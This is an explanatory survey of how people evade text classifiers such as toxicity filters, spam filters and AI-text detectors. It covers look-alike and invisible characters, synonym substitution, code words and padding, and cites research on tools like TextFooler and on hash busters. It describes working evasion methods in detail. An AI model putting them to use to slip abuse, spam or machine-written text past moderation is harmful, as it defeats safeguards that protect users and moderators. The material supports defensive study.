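Homoglyphs are characters that look identical or nearly identical to others but have different code points. Their effect depends on the tokeniser. Some subword tokenisers replace a whole word with a single "unknown" token if it contains a character they don't recognise, which makes a disguised insult indistinguishable from any other unfamiliar word. Many newer tokenisers avoid unknown tokens by falling back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, a Latin a is one byte and a Cyrillic а is two, so the model receives fragments of an English word with Cyrillic bytes between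 them. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites a finding that replacing 10 per cent of the characters changed the tokenisation 70 per cent of the time.

Accented and styled letters look different from plain ones but are still readable. Some programs remove accents before splitting the text into tokens, which restores the plain letters. Styled letters, such as bold, circled and extra-wide ones, have their own code points. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* that Unicode added many of them for mathematics or for compatibility with older character sets. A classifier may receive styled letters as unknown tokens or unusual fragments.

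Zero-width characters are stored in the text but take up no visible space. They have legitimate uses, such as controlling whether neighbouring letters join up in Persian. Inside an English word, a zero-width character either breaks the word into unusual pieces or, since some programs silently drop it, has no effect.

Some control characters change the order in which a screen displays text. Documents that mix English with Hebrew or Arabic need them because those scripts run from right to left. But a writer can also use them to store letters in the wrong order and still have them appear in the right order on screen. Other control characters, such as the backspace, delete what comes before them. A display that applies the backspace hides the extra letter before it, but the classifier still receives that letter. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, hid extra letters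 in "You are a coward and a fool" this way, and a toxicity detector's score for the sentence fell from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent.

The two invented classifiers, one reading words and the other trigrams, would score the altered insult as follows.

| Change to "idiot" | Reader sees | Word score | Trigram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | idiot | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Homoglyph for the third letter | idiot | 0.18 | 0.52 |
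| Accent on the third letter | idíot | 0.18 (0.92 if the program removes accents) | 0.52 (0.92) |
| Every letter circled | five circled letters | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One zero-width character in the middle | idiot | 0.18 (0.92 if the program drops it) | 0.71 (0.92) |
| Zero-width characters between all letters | idiot | 0.18 (0.92 if the program drops them) | 0.18 (0.92) |
| Two letters stored in the wrong order | idiot | 0.18 | 0.33 |
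| Extra letter and backspace in the middle | idiot | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Removing hidden characters fully restores the original text only when they are zero-width characters. Removing the control characters in the last two rows still leaves a scrambled word or a word with an extra letter.

### The cost to readers

Sighted people can read text with most of these changes as easily as before, because they read the shapes on the screen. Researchers have largely assumed this. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, compared the displayed shapes by computer and did not test them on people.

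Blind readers are worse off because screen readers, the programs that read text aloud, work from the code points. Depending on the program, they may mispronounce a word containing a foreign letter, announce a styled letter by its full technical name or skip the letter entirely.

Search also depends on code points. Boucher and colleagues got about 990 million Google results for "The meaning of life", but none after adding 250 invisible characters to the query. In a later paper, *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to manipulate the results of Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. A harasser who disguises a post this way therefore also hides it from anyone who searches for the offending word, including moderators.

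Moderators who rely on machine translation face a similar problem. In 2021, Google Translate turned "paypal" with one Cyrillic а into the Russian for "father". An English threat containing zero-width characters came out in Italian as "I love you".

### Tests on commercial systems in 2021

Criminals used these characters before researchers measured their effect. In 2018 the developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, discussed how to handle zero-width characters in sextortion emails. Late that year, a security company reported that phishers were putting the same characters into links to get past Microsoft's email protection.

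In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested zero-width characters on twelve commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used a sentiment program to find the negative words in 1,094 hateful tweets. In one version of each tweet, they put a single zero-width character in the middle of every negative word, and in another they put one between every two letters of those words. Eleven of the twelve services gave different results for the altered tweets, and eight of those were badly affected.

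The two services that detect abuse were not among the eight. Perspective's median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.84 with one character inserted per word, and to 0.83 with one inserted between all the letters. The median for Microsoft's Content Moderator fell from 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.86, respectively. With a threshold of 0.7, both would still have flagged at least half of the altered tweets. Services that rate sentiment varied much more. With a character between all the letters, Microsoft's median negativity score fell from 0.95 to 0.05, while Amazon's stayed at 0.86.

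Pajola and Conti couldn't see inside the services, so they trained their own neural networks to tell positive tweets from negative ones. The networks differed in whether they read words or characters, and in whether they discarded unfamiliar ones or replaced them with an "unknown" token. The table gives the percentage of negative tweets that each network labelled positive.

| Network | Unaltered | One zero-width character per negative word | One between all letters |
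|---|---|---|---|
| Words, with an "unknown" token | 6.25 | 37.29 | 36.62 |
| Words, unfamiliar ones discarded | 6.93 | 37.75 | 37.19 |
| Characters, with an "unknown" token | 7.57 | 12.53 | 21.34 |
| Characters, unfamiliar ones discarded | 5.27 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

A single insertion makes a word unrecognisable to a word network, so further insertions make no difference. The character network with an "unknown" token still receives the original letters, but each insertion adds more noise between them. The last network discards the noise and keeps the letters, so the obfuscation fails. Even the word networks labelled more than 60 per cent of the altered tweets correctly. Pajola and Conti suggest that this is partly because a tweet's tone can depend on more than its negative words.

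In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of change (homoglyphs, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions) on eight systems for tasks including translation and toxicity detection. Five were open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and three were commercial services from Google and Microsoft. The researchers allowed up to five changes per text and used a program to search for the most damaging ones. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds.

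Boucher and colleagues tested IBM's Toxic Content Classifier on 250 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75 per cent. Invisible characters had no effect on it or on two models for other tasks, one based on BERT and the other on a smaller version of BERT. The researchers suspect that the tokenisers ignore these characters, and BERT's standard tokeniser does delete them before it splits the text.

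Boucher and colleagues' search program could try many versions of a comment and see the classifier's score for each, whereas Pajola and Conti followed a fixed rule and got no feedback. This may partly explain why Boucher and colleagues found Perspective vulnerable, while it held up fairly well in Pajola and Conti's test. The two papers also used different kinds of characters, so comparing them doesn't show how much the search itself weakened the classifier. Both tested the 2021 versions of the services, and their figures can't be applied to current ones.

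### Detectors of machine-written text in 2026

Recent tests of these characters have focused on detectors of machine-written text, which rely on different features than toxicity classifiers do. Many of these detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples.

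Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine such detectors in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. They altered human texts as well as machine-written ones, which earlier tests had seldom done. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of unaltered human texts, then kept it for the altered ones. The table gives the results for five of the detectors, in per cent.

| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | Caught with zero-width characters | Caught with homoglyphs | Human texts flagged with zero-width characters | Human texts flagged with homoglyphs |
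|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 | 80 | 16 | 62 | 0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using GPT-Neo | 69 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using GPT-2 | 38 | 0 | 61 | 0 | 70 |
| Log-likelihood, using GPT-Neo | 21 | 95 | 11 | 98 | 0 |
| Trained classifier based on RoBERTa | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When texts contained zero-width characters, the log-likelihood detector flagged 95 per cent of the machine-written ones and 98 per cent of the human ones, so it was reacting to the characters and not to who wrote the text. The trained classifier caught none of the machine-written texts. The two versions of Fast-DetectGPT apply the same method with different language models, yet homoglyphs made one flag far fewer machine-written texts and the other flag more. Someone who hides such characters in a machine-written essay therefore can't know whether they will make it more or less likely to be flagged.

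These false positive rates apply to heavily altered texts, in which the zero-width insertions left almost no run of three original characters intact. An honest writer might pick up a few stray characters by copying from a web page, but Shill and Nandi did not measure the effect of so few.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports the effect of smaller changes on another RoBERTa-based detector, which caught every unaltered text. When homoglyphs replaced 5 per cent of the characters, or about 15 per text, 13 per cent of the texts evaded it. The evasion rate rose to 32 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent of the characters and to 41 per cent when they replaced 20 per cent, but replacing more made no further difference. The paper attributes the evasion to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. The new tokens are more likely to be rare than unknown, because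 RoBERTa's tokeniser represents characters missing from its vocabulary as bytes.

None of these figures applies directly to moderation, because a toxicity classifier doesn't measure how predictable a text is. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate Chinese, covers changes to the written form of the characters. Results for English are a poor guide to Chinese moderation, because Unicode lists almost no homoglyphs for Chinese characters.

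### Whether the characters reach the classifier

Look-alike and invisible characters work only if they are still in the text when it reaches the classifier. Homoglyphs are the most likely to remain because they are ordinary letters in another language, so a platform with Russian users, for example, can't simply delete every Cyrillic а.

Platforms remove zero-width characters more often. According to an account Dilworth cites of StegCloak, a program that hides messages in invisible characters, platforms block so many of these characters that only two remain usable. Copying and pasting can also remove them, although some programs keep them. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* that text messages preserve both homoglyphs and zero-width characters, but the app they used to send the messages corrupted the reordering controls. Deletions are also hard to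 pass on, because most systems leave out deleted text when someone copies a passage, so an attacker would usually have to send the stored characters straight to the classifier.

Fonts can also reveal a homoglyph. If a font has no shape for a character, the screen usually shows a placeholder such as an empty box. Some devices take the missing character from another font, so a homoglyph that is undetectable on one phone may stand out on another.

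Some software deliberately exposes homoglyphs. In July 2000, scammers used a web address that looked like paypal.com but had a capital I in place of the small l. Most browsers now show addresses in lower case, which reveals that trick. They also convert an address that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters into a plain code beginning with "xn--". They do this only for web addresses, so the same mixture in a comment or an email looks normal.

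### Finding the traces

A word list can't include every disguised spelling. Nemecek and colleagues calculated how many interchangeable forms a character has on average in 40 language varieties. They measured this in bits, so a character with k forms, including its ordinary one, counts as log₂ k. English averages 4.78 bits per character, or about 27 forms. At that rate, there are about 10²³ ways to encode the sixteen characters of "You are an idiot". Many of these use styled letters that a reader would notice. Counting only the characters that Unicode recommends for identifiers, such as names in program code, lowers the average to 1.42 bits, which still allows about seven million versions.

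A program doesn't need to list these versions, because it can check each character separately. Unicode publishes a list of characters that people are likely to confuse and a method for finding words that mix alphabets. These checks don't detect synonyms, which are ordinary words spelled normally. Shill and Nandi's cleaning program exactly restored 97 per cent of the texts with zero-width characters, but none of those with synonyms.

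No single check finds everything. A search for mixed alphabets misses most styled letters, because Unicode doesn't assign them to a foreign alphabet. Nemecek and colleagues found that, in languages that use Latin letters, 93 to 95 per cent of the capacity remained after they ruled out substitutes from other alphabets.

Unusual characters also do not prove that text has been disguised. In 22 of the 40 language varieties, the researchers' sample of ordinary text already contained some of the invisible characters they wanted to insert. A filter that treated all of them as suspicious would flag many harmless messages in those languages.

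Software can add these characters without the writer's knowledge. In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were leaving an unusual type of narrow space in their longer answers. The spaces looked normal and remained when the text was pasted into Google Docs. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

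## Synonyms, paraphrases and code words

"You are a fool" passes a spelling check because it contains only dictionary words in ordinary letters, but it insults its reader much as "You are an idiot" does. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, note that spelling or syntax checks easily catch altered characters but usually miss a well-chosen synonym.

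If training has given "fool" a weight of 1.2 in the invented classifier, compared with 4 for "idiot", then "You are a fool" totals 1.7 and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.43. The trigram version gives only 0.18, because "fool" and "idiot" have no run of three characters in common and only "you" counts. Reading smaller pieces helped against misspellings because some pieces of the word survived, but none survive when a synonym replaces it.

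### Similar meanings, unequal weights

Training can give two words with the same meaning very different weights, because one may appear in far more harmless messages than the other. "Fool" appears in April fool jokes and in remarks such as "Don't let the weather fool you". With a weight of 1.2, the remark about the weather scores 0.43 and passes, whereas a weight of 4 would raise its score to 0.92. The low weight is reasonable given the training data, but it also lets "fool" through when it is used as an insult. Wang and colleagues address this by giving each group of synonyms one shared code before the classifier processes the text.

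Most synonyms hardly affect a classifier, but a few affect it a great deal. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, tested a small neural network that labelled 88.8 per cent of film reviews correctly as positive or negative. When a program swapped in synonyms at random, accuracy fell only to 80.6 per cent, even though the program kept trying until the network made a mistake. When another program picked the words and synonyms that changed the score most, accuracy fell to 26.3 per cent. For news stories sorted by topic, the corresponding figures were 90.5, 84.7 and 63.0 per cent. Accuracy probably fell less on news because a sports report, for example, contains so many words about sport that replacing a few leaves plenty of evidence of its topic.

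### Where the substitutes come from

A program that substitutes synonyms needs a source for them, and the oldest is a thesaurus. Researchers often use WordNet, a large database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. People compiled the sets, so the words in each share a meaning, but a word with several meanings belongs to several sets, and a program may choose from the wrong one. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, print a film review in which "a fabric of complex ideas" has become "a cloth of complex ideas". "Cloth" can replace "fabric" when it means woven material, but here it means structure. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues for this reason that a replacement has to suit the whole sentence, which the nearest thesaurus entry may not.

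A word embedding is a second source of synonyms. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that usually appear nearby. The program compares two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The words with the highest cosine to a given word serve as its synonyms. This method covers slang and recent words that no thesaurus lists, but it also places opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together because they appear in similar contexts.

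Counter-fitting reduces this problem by using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to adjust the vectors, moving synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. It can't correct every pair. Words that are merely related remain neighbours, and all the meanings of "ride" share a single vector because this kind of embedding has only one per word.

The third source is a language model. BERT's developers trained it to predict words hidden from English text, so a program can hide a word in any sentence and use BERT to predict replacements. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) used this method. The replacements fit the grammar and the subject, which a thesaurus can't guarantee, but they don't necessarily mean the same as the hidden word. For example, BERT could replace "superb" with "dreadful" in "The film was superb" because both words make a natural sentence.

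Results also depend on the language. *destroR* (2025) tested attacks on classifiers of Bangla text and found one method of this third kind nearly useless, because its language model rarely produced a word that both made sense and changed the classifier's output.

### What the automatic checks miss

Most programs filter candidate replacements before using them. One filter requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. This prevents many ungrammatical sentences but not changes of meaning, because antonyms are usually the same part of speech. The filter also fails when the program mislabels the original word's part of speech. "Biking" can be a noun or a verb, and one program turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

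That program was TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Later researchers examined it more closely than most. It took synonyms from a counter-fitted embedding and checked their part of speech. It then used another program, which turns sentences into vectors, to compare the altered sentence with the original, and rejected any replacement that lowered the similarity too far. Jin and colleagues show the benefit of this last check with a film described as "like a south of the border melrose place". Without the check, TextFooler replaced "place" with "mise". With it, TextFooler chose "spot", which is better English, but the phrase no longer names the television series *Melrose Place*.

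These similarity scores may mostly measure how much of the text has changed. Across their classification tests, Jin and colleagues found that average similarity fell almost linearly as the share of words replaced rose, with an r² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. They took this as a sign that both measures were useful. But changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review, and a score that tracks the amount of change so closely can reflect little about which word changed. Herel and colleagues' pair of opposite sentences, which scored 0.90 for similarity, is consistent with this.

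Jin and colleagues observed that their checking program was less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 words, a category that includes many insults. *destroR* warns that a different program can overestimate how much of the meaning survives in very short Bangla messages.

Grammar checkers' results also differ from readers' judgments. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people comparing altered texts with their originals thought 40.6 per cent of the altered texts contained new errors, while an automatic checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7 per cent.

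### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

According to its developers, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent by replacing about one word in six. On customer reviews of businesses, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 6.6 per cent. TextFooler was less useful for evasion in a test on news. It could easily make a classifier label a real article as fake, but it had much more difficulty making a fake one pass as real.

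Jin and colleagues also had people check 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered sentences from a test of logical inference, with two native English speakers on each task. On the film reviews, the judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92 per cent of the time. They also rated each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. These results suggest that TextFooler rarely changed the meaning.

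In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that alterations by TextFooler and an older program, GeneticAttack, did not preserve meaning well enough. TextFooler, for example, had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They selected 100 successful alterations for each combination of program and collection of texts. Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared each altered text with the original and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved its meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed, the point at which people on average agree.

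The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. Morris and colleagues argue that people who are asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes if the texts share most of their words, even if the changed words alter the meaning. Jin and colleagues asked about similarity, and they also had far fewer judges.

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler to find out how much of its success depended on lenient checks. They used more ratings from workers to set how similar two words, or two sentences, had to be for people to agree that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar checker. The table compares how the two versions performed against BERT. Workers rated meaning only for the first three collections.

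| Texts | Success rate, TextFooler (%) | Success rate, stricter version (%) | Meaning preserved, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning preserved, stricter version (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Reviews of businesses | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Inference, from image captions | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
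| Inference, from mixed sources | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

TextFooler's lower rates under the strict filter may understate the share of texts that someone could reword successfully without changing the meaning, because the filter also discards some synonyms that readers would accept. The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate most. Removing it raised the rate on film-review sentences from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it by only one point. A more exhaustive search under the strict rules raised the rate to 12.0 per cent, but needed more than a hundred times as many queries to the classifier.

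Other tests of TextFooler had mixed results. *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduced a rival method, had three people label each altered text in a task that involved judging whether two questions had the same meaning. Their accuracy on TextFooler's versions dropped to 71.5 per cent, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) was more favourable: in one of its conditions, readers found TextFooler's sentences slightly more fluent than the originals, and the automatic scores for meaning generally matched the readers' judgements. But it ranked TextFooler best overall only in comparison with other attacks, so TextFooler could still fall short of the standard that Morris and colleagues set.

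Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey covered nine methods, so readers can also use it to compare sources of substitutes. Participants judged more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews, then compared four altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Source of substitutes | Methods | Readers gave the original label (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
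|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in an embedding | FGA, IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler | 84.2 to 87.5 | 2.09 to 2.67 |
| WordNet | PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning | PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 |
| A language model's suggestions | BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE | 55.4 to 71.1 | 1.7 to 2.07 |
| None (untouched reviews) | – | 88.8 | – |

The methods that took replacement words from language models did worst, as expected, since these models can suggest opposites. The methods also differ in their checks, so the source of the words may not be the only cause. The number of replaced words is unlikely to explain the difference, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it had no effect on whether readers gave the original label. *BERT-ATTACK*'s own evaluation had more favourable results, with three judges giving the correct label to 85 per cent of its altered film reviews.

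In this survey, readers gave TextFooler's altered reviews the original label 85.9 per cent of the time, with no statistically significant difference from untouched reviews, but rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". These results are compatible because a review can lose its details and remain a complaint. That loss matters less for an insult, which only has to remain insulting, than for a fraudulent email, which needs its details to tell the victim what to do.

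How much to correct a reported evasion rate depends on whether the altered text must keep its category or its meaning. Across all nine methods, readers gave altered reviews the original label 81 per cent as often as untouched ones, so if only the category must stay the same, about 81 of every 100 reported successes would still count. Requiring the meaning to stay the same lowers the rate much more. That rule cut Herel and colleagues' rate on hateful tweets by more than half, and TextFooler's rates fell from 85 to 95 per cent to between 5 and 15 per cent under Morris and colleagues' stricter checks.

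The participants suspected most of the altered reviews, and 21.4 per cent of the unaltered ones, of being the work of a computer. When they suspected an altered review, they could pick out 45 per cent of the changed words. Reviews with more changes aroused more suspicion, so replacing every risky word makes a text sound less natural even if its label stays the same.

### Tests on newer classifiers

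These methods still worked on larger models. Ouyang and colleagues asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT to label 983 Amazon product reviews and 1,101 sentences from film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Synonyms succeeded on 36 per cent of the product reviews and 52 per cent of the film review sentences, compared with 13 and 19 per cent for typing errors and 24 and 13 per cent for look-alike characters. ChatGPT evidently classified many misspelled texts correctly but made more mistakes when words were replaced with synonyms.

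These success rates are shares of all the texts, not evasion rates. Ouyang and colleagues do not report testing whether readers thought the meaning had changed. In the "cloth of complex ideas" example, ChatGPT changed its answer from positive to neutral, which is hard to call a mistake.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) also shows that synonyms can change the labels large language models give to film reviews, in both directions. It treats its replacements as "previously vetted" synonyms because they come from a counter-fitted embedding. TextFooler also took its replacements from a counter-fitted embedding, but the workers in Morris and colleagues' study did not, on average, agree that they preserved the meaning.

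Automatic scores for similarity in meaning can still be badly wrong. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces or deletes words to deceive three misinformation classifiers, including a RoBERTa model trained on attacks of this type. RoBERTa also supplied the replacement words. On a fact-checking task, the method deceived the trained model every time, and an automatic score put the similarity in meaning at 0.84 out of 1. Human judges reviewed a sample from the same task, almost all of it aimed at that model, and decided that 63 per cent of the altered texts changed the original meaning, 30 per cent were nonsense and 7 per cent kept the meaning, so the success rate would be very low if only the last group counted.

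Fazla and colleagues blame the changed meanings on the language model's suggestions, which included antonyms. They suspect that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. A method that only replaced words might therefore do better.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) report in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* that adversarial changes to text can reduce the accuracy of toxicity classifiers to nearly zero. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's moderation model. In some cases, much of the weakness lay in a single attention head, one of the many small components that combine information from different words. Switching off one head raised accuracy on altered comments by up to 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 37.3 for Llama Guard 2, with almost no loss on ordinary text. A large network can therefore depend too much on one component, much as the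 invented classifier depends on one word. Comments about some minority groups were also easier to disguise than comments about others.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

A paraphrase does not have to use synonyms. "A brick would beat you at chess" means roughly the same as "You are an idiot", but the two sentences share only the word "you", and the invented classifier gives the first a score of 0.18. None of its words are worth adding to a word list, since "brick" and "chess" are harmless. A classifier has to infer what the comparison implies about the reader.

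Paraphrase is harder to study than substitution because a program can't compare the two versions word by word. It also falls outside the guarantees that some researchers compute for classifiers. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies a decision only against replacing each word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding. Morris and colleagues point out that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, but the output of paraphrasing programs may not, so it needs the same human checks.

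*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested synonym substitution and paraphrasing on a detector of machine-written text. Randomly replacing words with WordNet synonyms lowered the detector's accuracy gradually as the share of replaced words grew, while paraphrasing whole sentences lowered it more sharply. This result is weak evidence about toxicity classifiers, because the detector looks for traces of how a machine chose and arranged its words, and paraphrasing removes them. A paraphrased insult is still insulting, so a toxicity classifier that detects meaning should still flag it.

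### Words that mean what a group agrees they mean

Suppose a group of schoolchildren start using "lamp" to mean "idiot". "You are a lamp" scores 0.18, and no thesaurus, embedding or language model would have suggested the word, since it has nothing to do with stupidity outside the group. Unlike a synonym such as "fool", which any English speaker understands, a code word works only for people who have learned the convention.

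*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) classifies disguised expressions by how readers recover their meaning. Some are ordinary words, such as "lamp", that acquire a second meaning through use. Others are aliases, such as Alex Pearlman's "the Island Man", which replace a particular person's name and require readers to know something about that person. Expressions can also rely on hints, metaphors or emojis, and a single expression can combine several of these methods, none of which requires an unusual spelling.

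Context can sometimes reveal a code word. "You are a lamp" is an odd sentence, and a program that compares how people use a word in one forum with how they use it elsewhere may detect the difference. Firoozfar and colleagues note that such methods typically need some known terms to start from. Moderators who learn a code word can't simply add it to the list. If the invented classifier gave "lamp" a weight of 4, the harmless question "Can you lend me a lamp?" would score 0.92. The schoolchildren could also switch to "kettle" as soon as they noticed the change, though they would have to tell one another first. In tests with language models as the readers, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that stronger disguises were harder both to detect and to understand.

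Firoozfar and colleagues tested how well current language models notice disguised meanings of all these kinds, including respellings. Two trained annotators read 1,400 captions from TikTok and 600 posts from Bluesky, another social network, and found at least one coded expression in 44.8 per cent of them. This share does not represent ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately included many with likely code words. The table shows the percentage of posts that each program correctly classified as coded or uncoded. The language models received four worked examples, with or without definitions of the ways people disguise meaning.

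| Program | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| Classifier that counts words | 68.1 | – |
| Classifier that counts character sequences | 68.4 | – |
| Similarity to known code words in an embedding | 51.5 | – |

The embedding did worse than labelling every post "uncoded", which would have been correct for 55.2 per cent of the posts. The two counting classifiers did somewhat better than that baseline, even though the researchers never put posts collected with the same search term in both the training and the test data. This separation imitates the arrival of a new code word, which is the hardest case for a classifier that depends on particular strings.

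The language models were worse at finding the expressions. GPT-5.4 found 48.3 per cent of them without the definitions and 62.3 per cent with them, but with the definitions it also marked ordinary phrases by mistake more often. Four older sets of definitions, each written for a narrower purpose, helped less, and some made the models' answers worse than no definitions did.

These scores leave out any code that both annotators missed. If neither knew that "lamp" was an insult, the post would count as uncoded, and a model that missed the insult would be marked correct.

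## Added words and random noise

A writer can also leave a message unchanged and add other text around it. This padding may be a few harmless words, a page from an old novel or a string of random letters. "You are an idiot" followed by a recipe is still an insult, and the reader has nothing to decode. Inserting symbols or invisible characters inside a word is a different method because it changes the word itself.

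### How padding changes the result

Added words with negative weights offset the positive weights of the original text. If "recipe", "onion", "soup" and "simmer" each had a weight of −0.8 in the invented classifier, adding all four to the insult would lower the sum of the weights from 4.5 to 1.3 and the score from 0.92 to 0.33.

Neutral words, which have a weight of 0, don't affect that classifier, but they do affect one that averages the weights instead of adding them up. Suppose its formula is

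score = sigmoid(4 × mean weight − 2)

The four words of the insult have a mean weight of 1.125, so the score is again 0.92. Adding eight neutral words lowers the mean to 0.375 and the score to 0.38, an effect called dilution. Five neutral words would have been enough, since they bring the score to exactly 0.5, but no number of them can push it below 0.12, the score of a text with no weighted words.

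Padding can also hide a message from filters that look for copies of known spam. Such a filter computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole text and compares it with the hashes of messages that people have reported. With an ordinary hash function such as MD5, changing one character produces an entirely different hash, so a padded copy no longer matches the reported message.

| Added to "You are an idiot" | Classifier that adds weights | Classifier that averages weights | Filter for exact copies |
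|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 | match |
| One random string | 0.92 | 0.83 | no match |
| Eight neutral words | 0.92 | 0.38 | no match |
| Four words weighted −0.8 | 0.33 | 0.21 | no match |

A word list that contains "idiot" flags all four versions, because the word is still there.

### Hash busters

Filters that recognise copies date from the 1990s. *System and method for counteracting message filtering*, a patent with a priority date of December 1998, describes deleting duplicates as a known way to stop spam. In *anti-spam that actually works*, Morley (1999) told a mailing list how he had hidden fake email addresses in web pages and computed an MD5 hash of the body of each spam message they received. By March 2001, Leitl (2001), in *killing spam with message body matching*, had asked another list for a better method because spammers were putting random strings in their messages.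 These strings became known as hash busters.

One response was to delete likely hash busters before computing a message's code. *spampot* (Mason, 2003) describes a script that did this, removing text such as a line containing a single unbroken string. Another response was to use a code that changes only slightly when the text does. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2004) tested a version of one such code, Nilsimsa. It sorts a message's three-character sequences into 256 groups and uses one bit per group to record whether that group is unusually full. Two unrelated messages should agree on about 128 bits by chance, and identical ones agree on all 256.

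Nilsimsa's designer had counted two messages as the same if they agreed on more than 152 bits. Damiani and colleagues calculated that two unrelated messages would pass that test about once in 7,400 comparisons. A filter that compares each email with a million known spam messages would therefore find false matches for practically every one. They raised the threshold to 182 bits and found no false positives among 2,500 legitimate messages.

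The code still recognised spam after Damiani and colleagues added random text up to two and a half times as long as the original. Random text fills all the groups at about the same rate, so it hardly changes which ones are unusually full. Text composed to fill particular groups defeated the code at only a tenth of the message's length. To counter this, they proposed computing several codes with different groupings, because text aimed at one did not work against another.

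Spam Resource's *What is Hashbusting?* (2010) calls hash busting "a lost cause" because nearly every filter that looked for copies could by then tolerate small differences. It adds that many email providers suspended customers who used hash busters, treating their use as evidence of intent to spam. Tibeica and Toma (2012) later proposed another text fingerprint that tolerates such differences, for the security company Bitdefender, in *Automatically detecting spam at the cloud level using text fingerprints*.

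### Good words against spam filters

By then many filters also scored the words in a message. The most popular design, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email, then adds up the weights. A weight of −0.8 means a word is about 2.2 times as common in legitimate email. Naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, so it can't account for the soup recipe being unrelated to the rest of the message.

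Spammers took up padding quickly. In January 2004, according to a Wired article circulated by Information Security News, a developer of the free filter SpamBayes said that at least half the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Until recently, he had seen only one or two such messages a week. The Vindicator's *E-mail marketers take poetic license with spam* quotes an expert who said spammers pasted in passages from old novels to lower the proportion of trigger words. A SpamAssassin (2004) presentation shows that some of the padding was in barely visible fonts.

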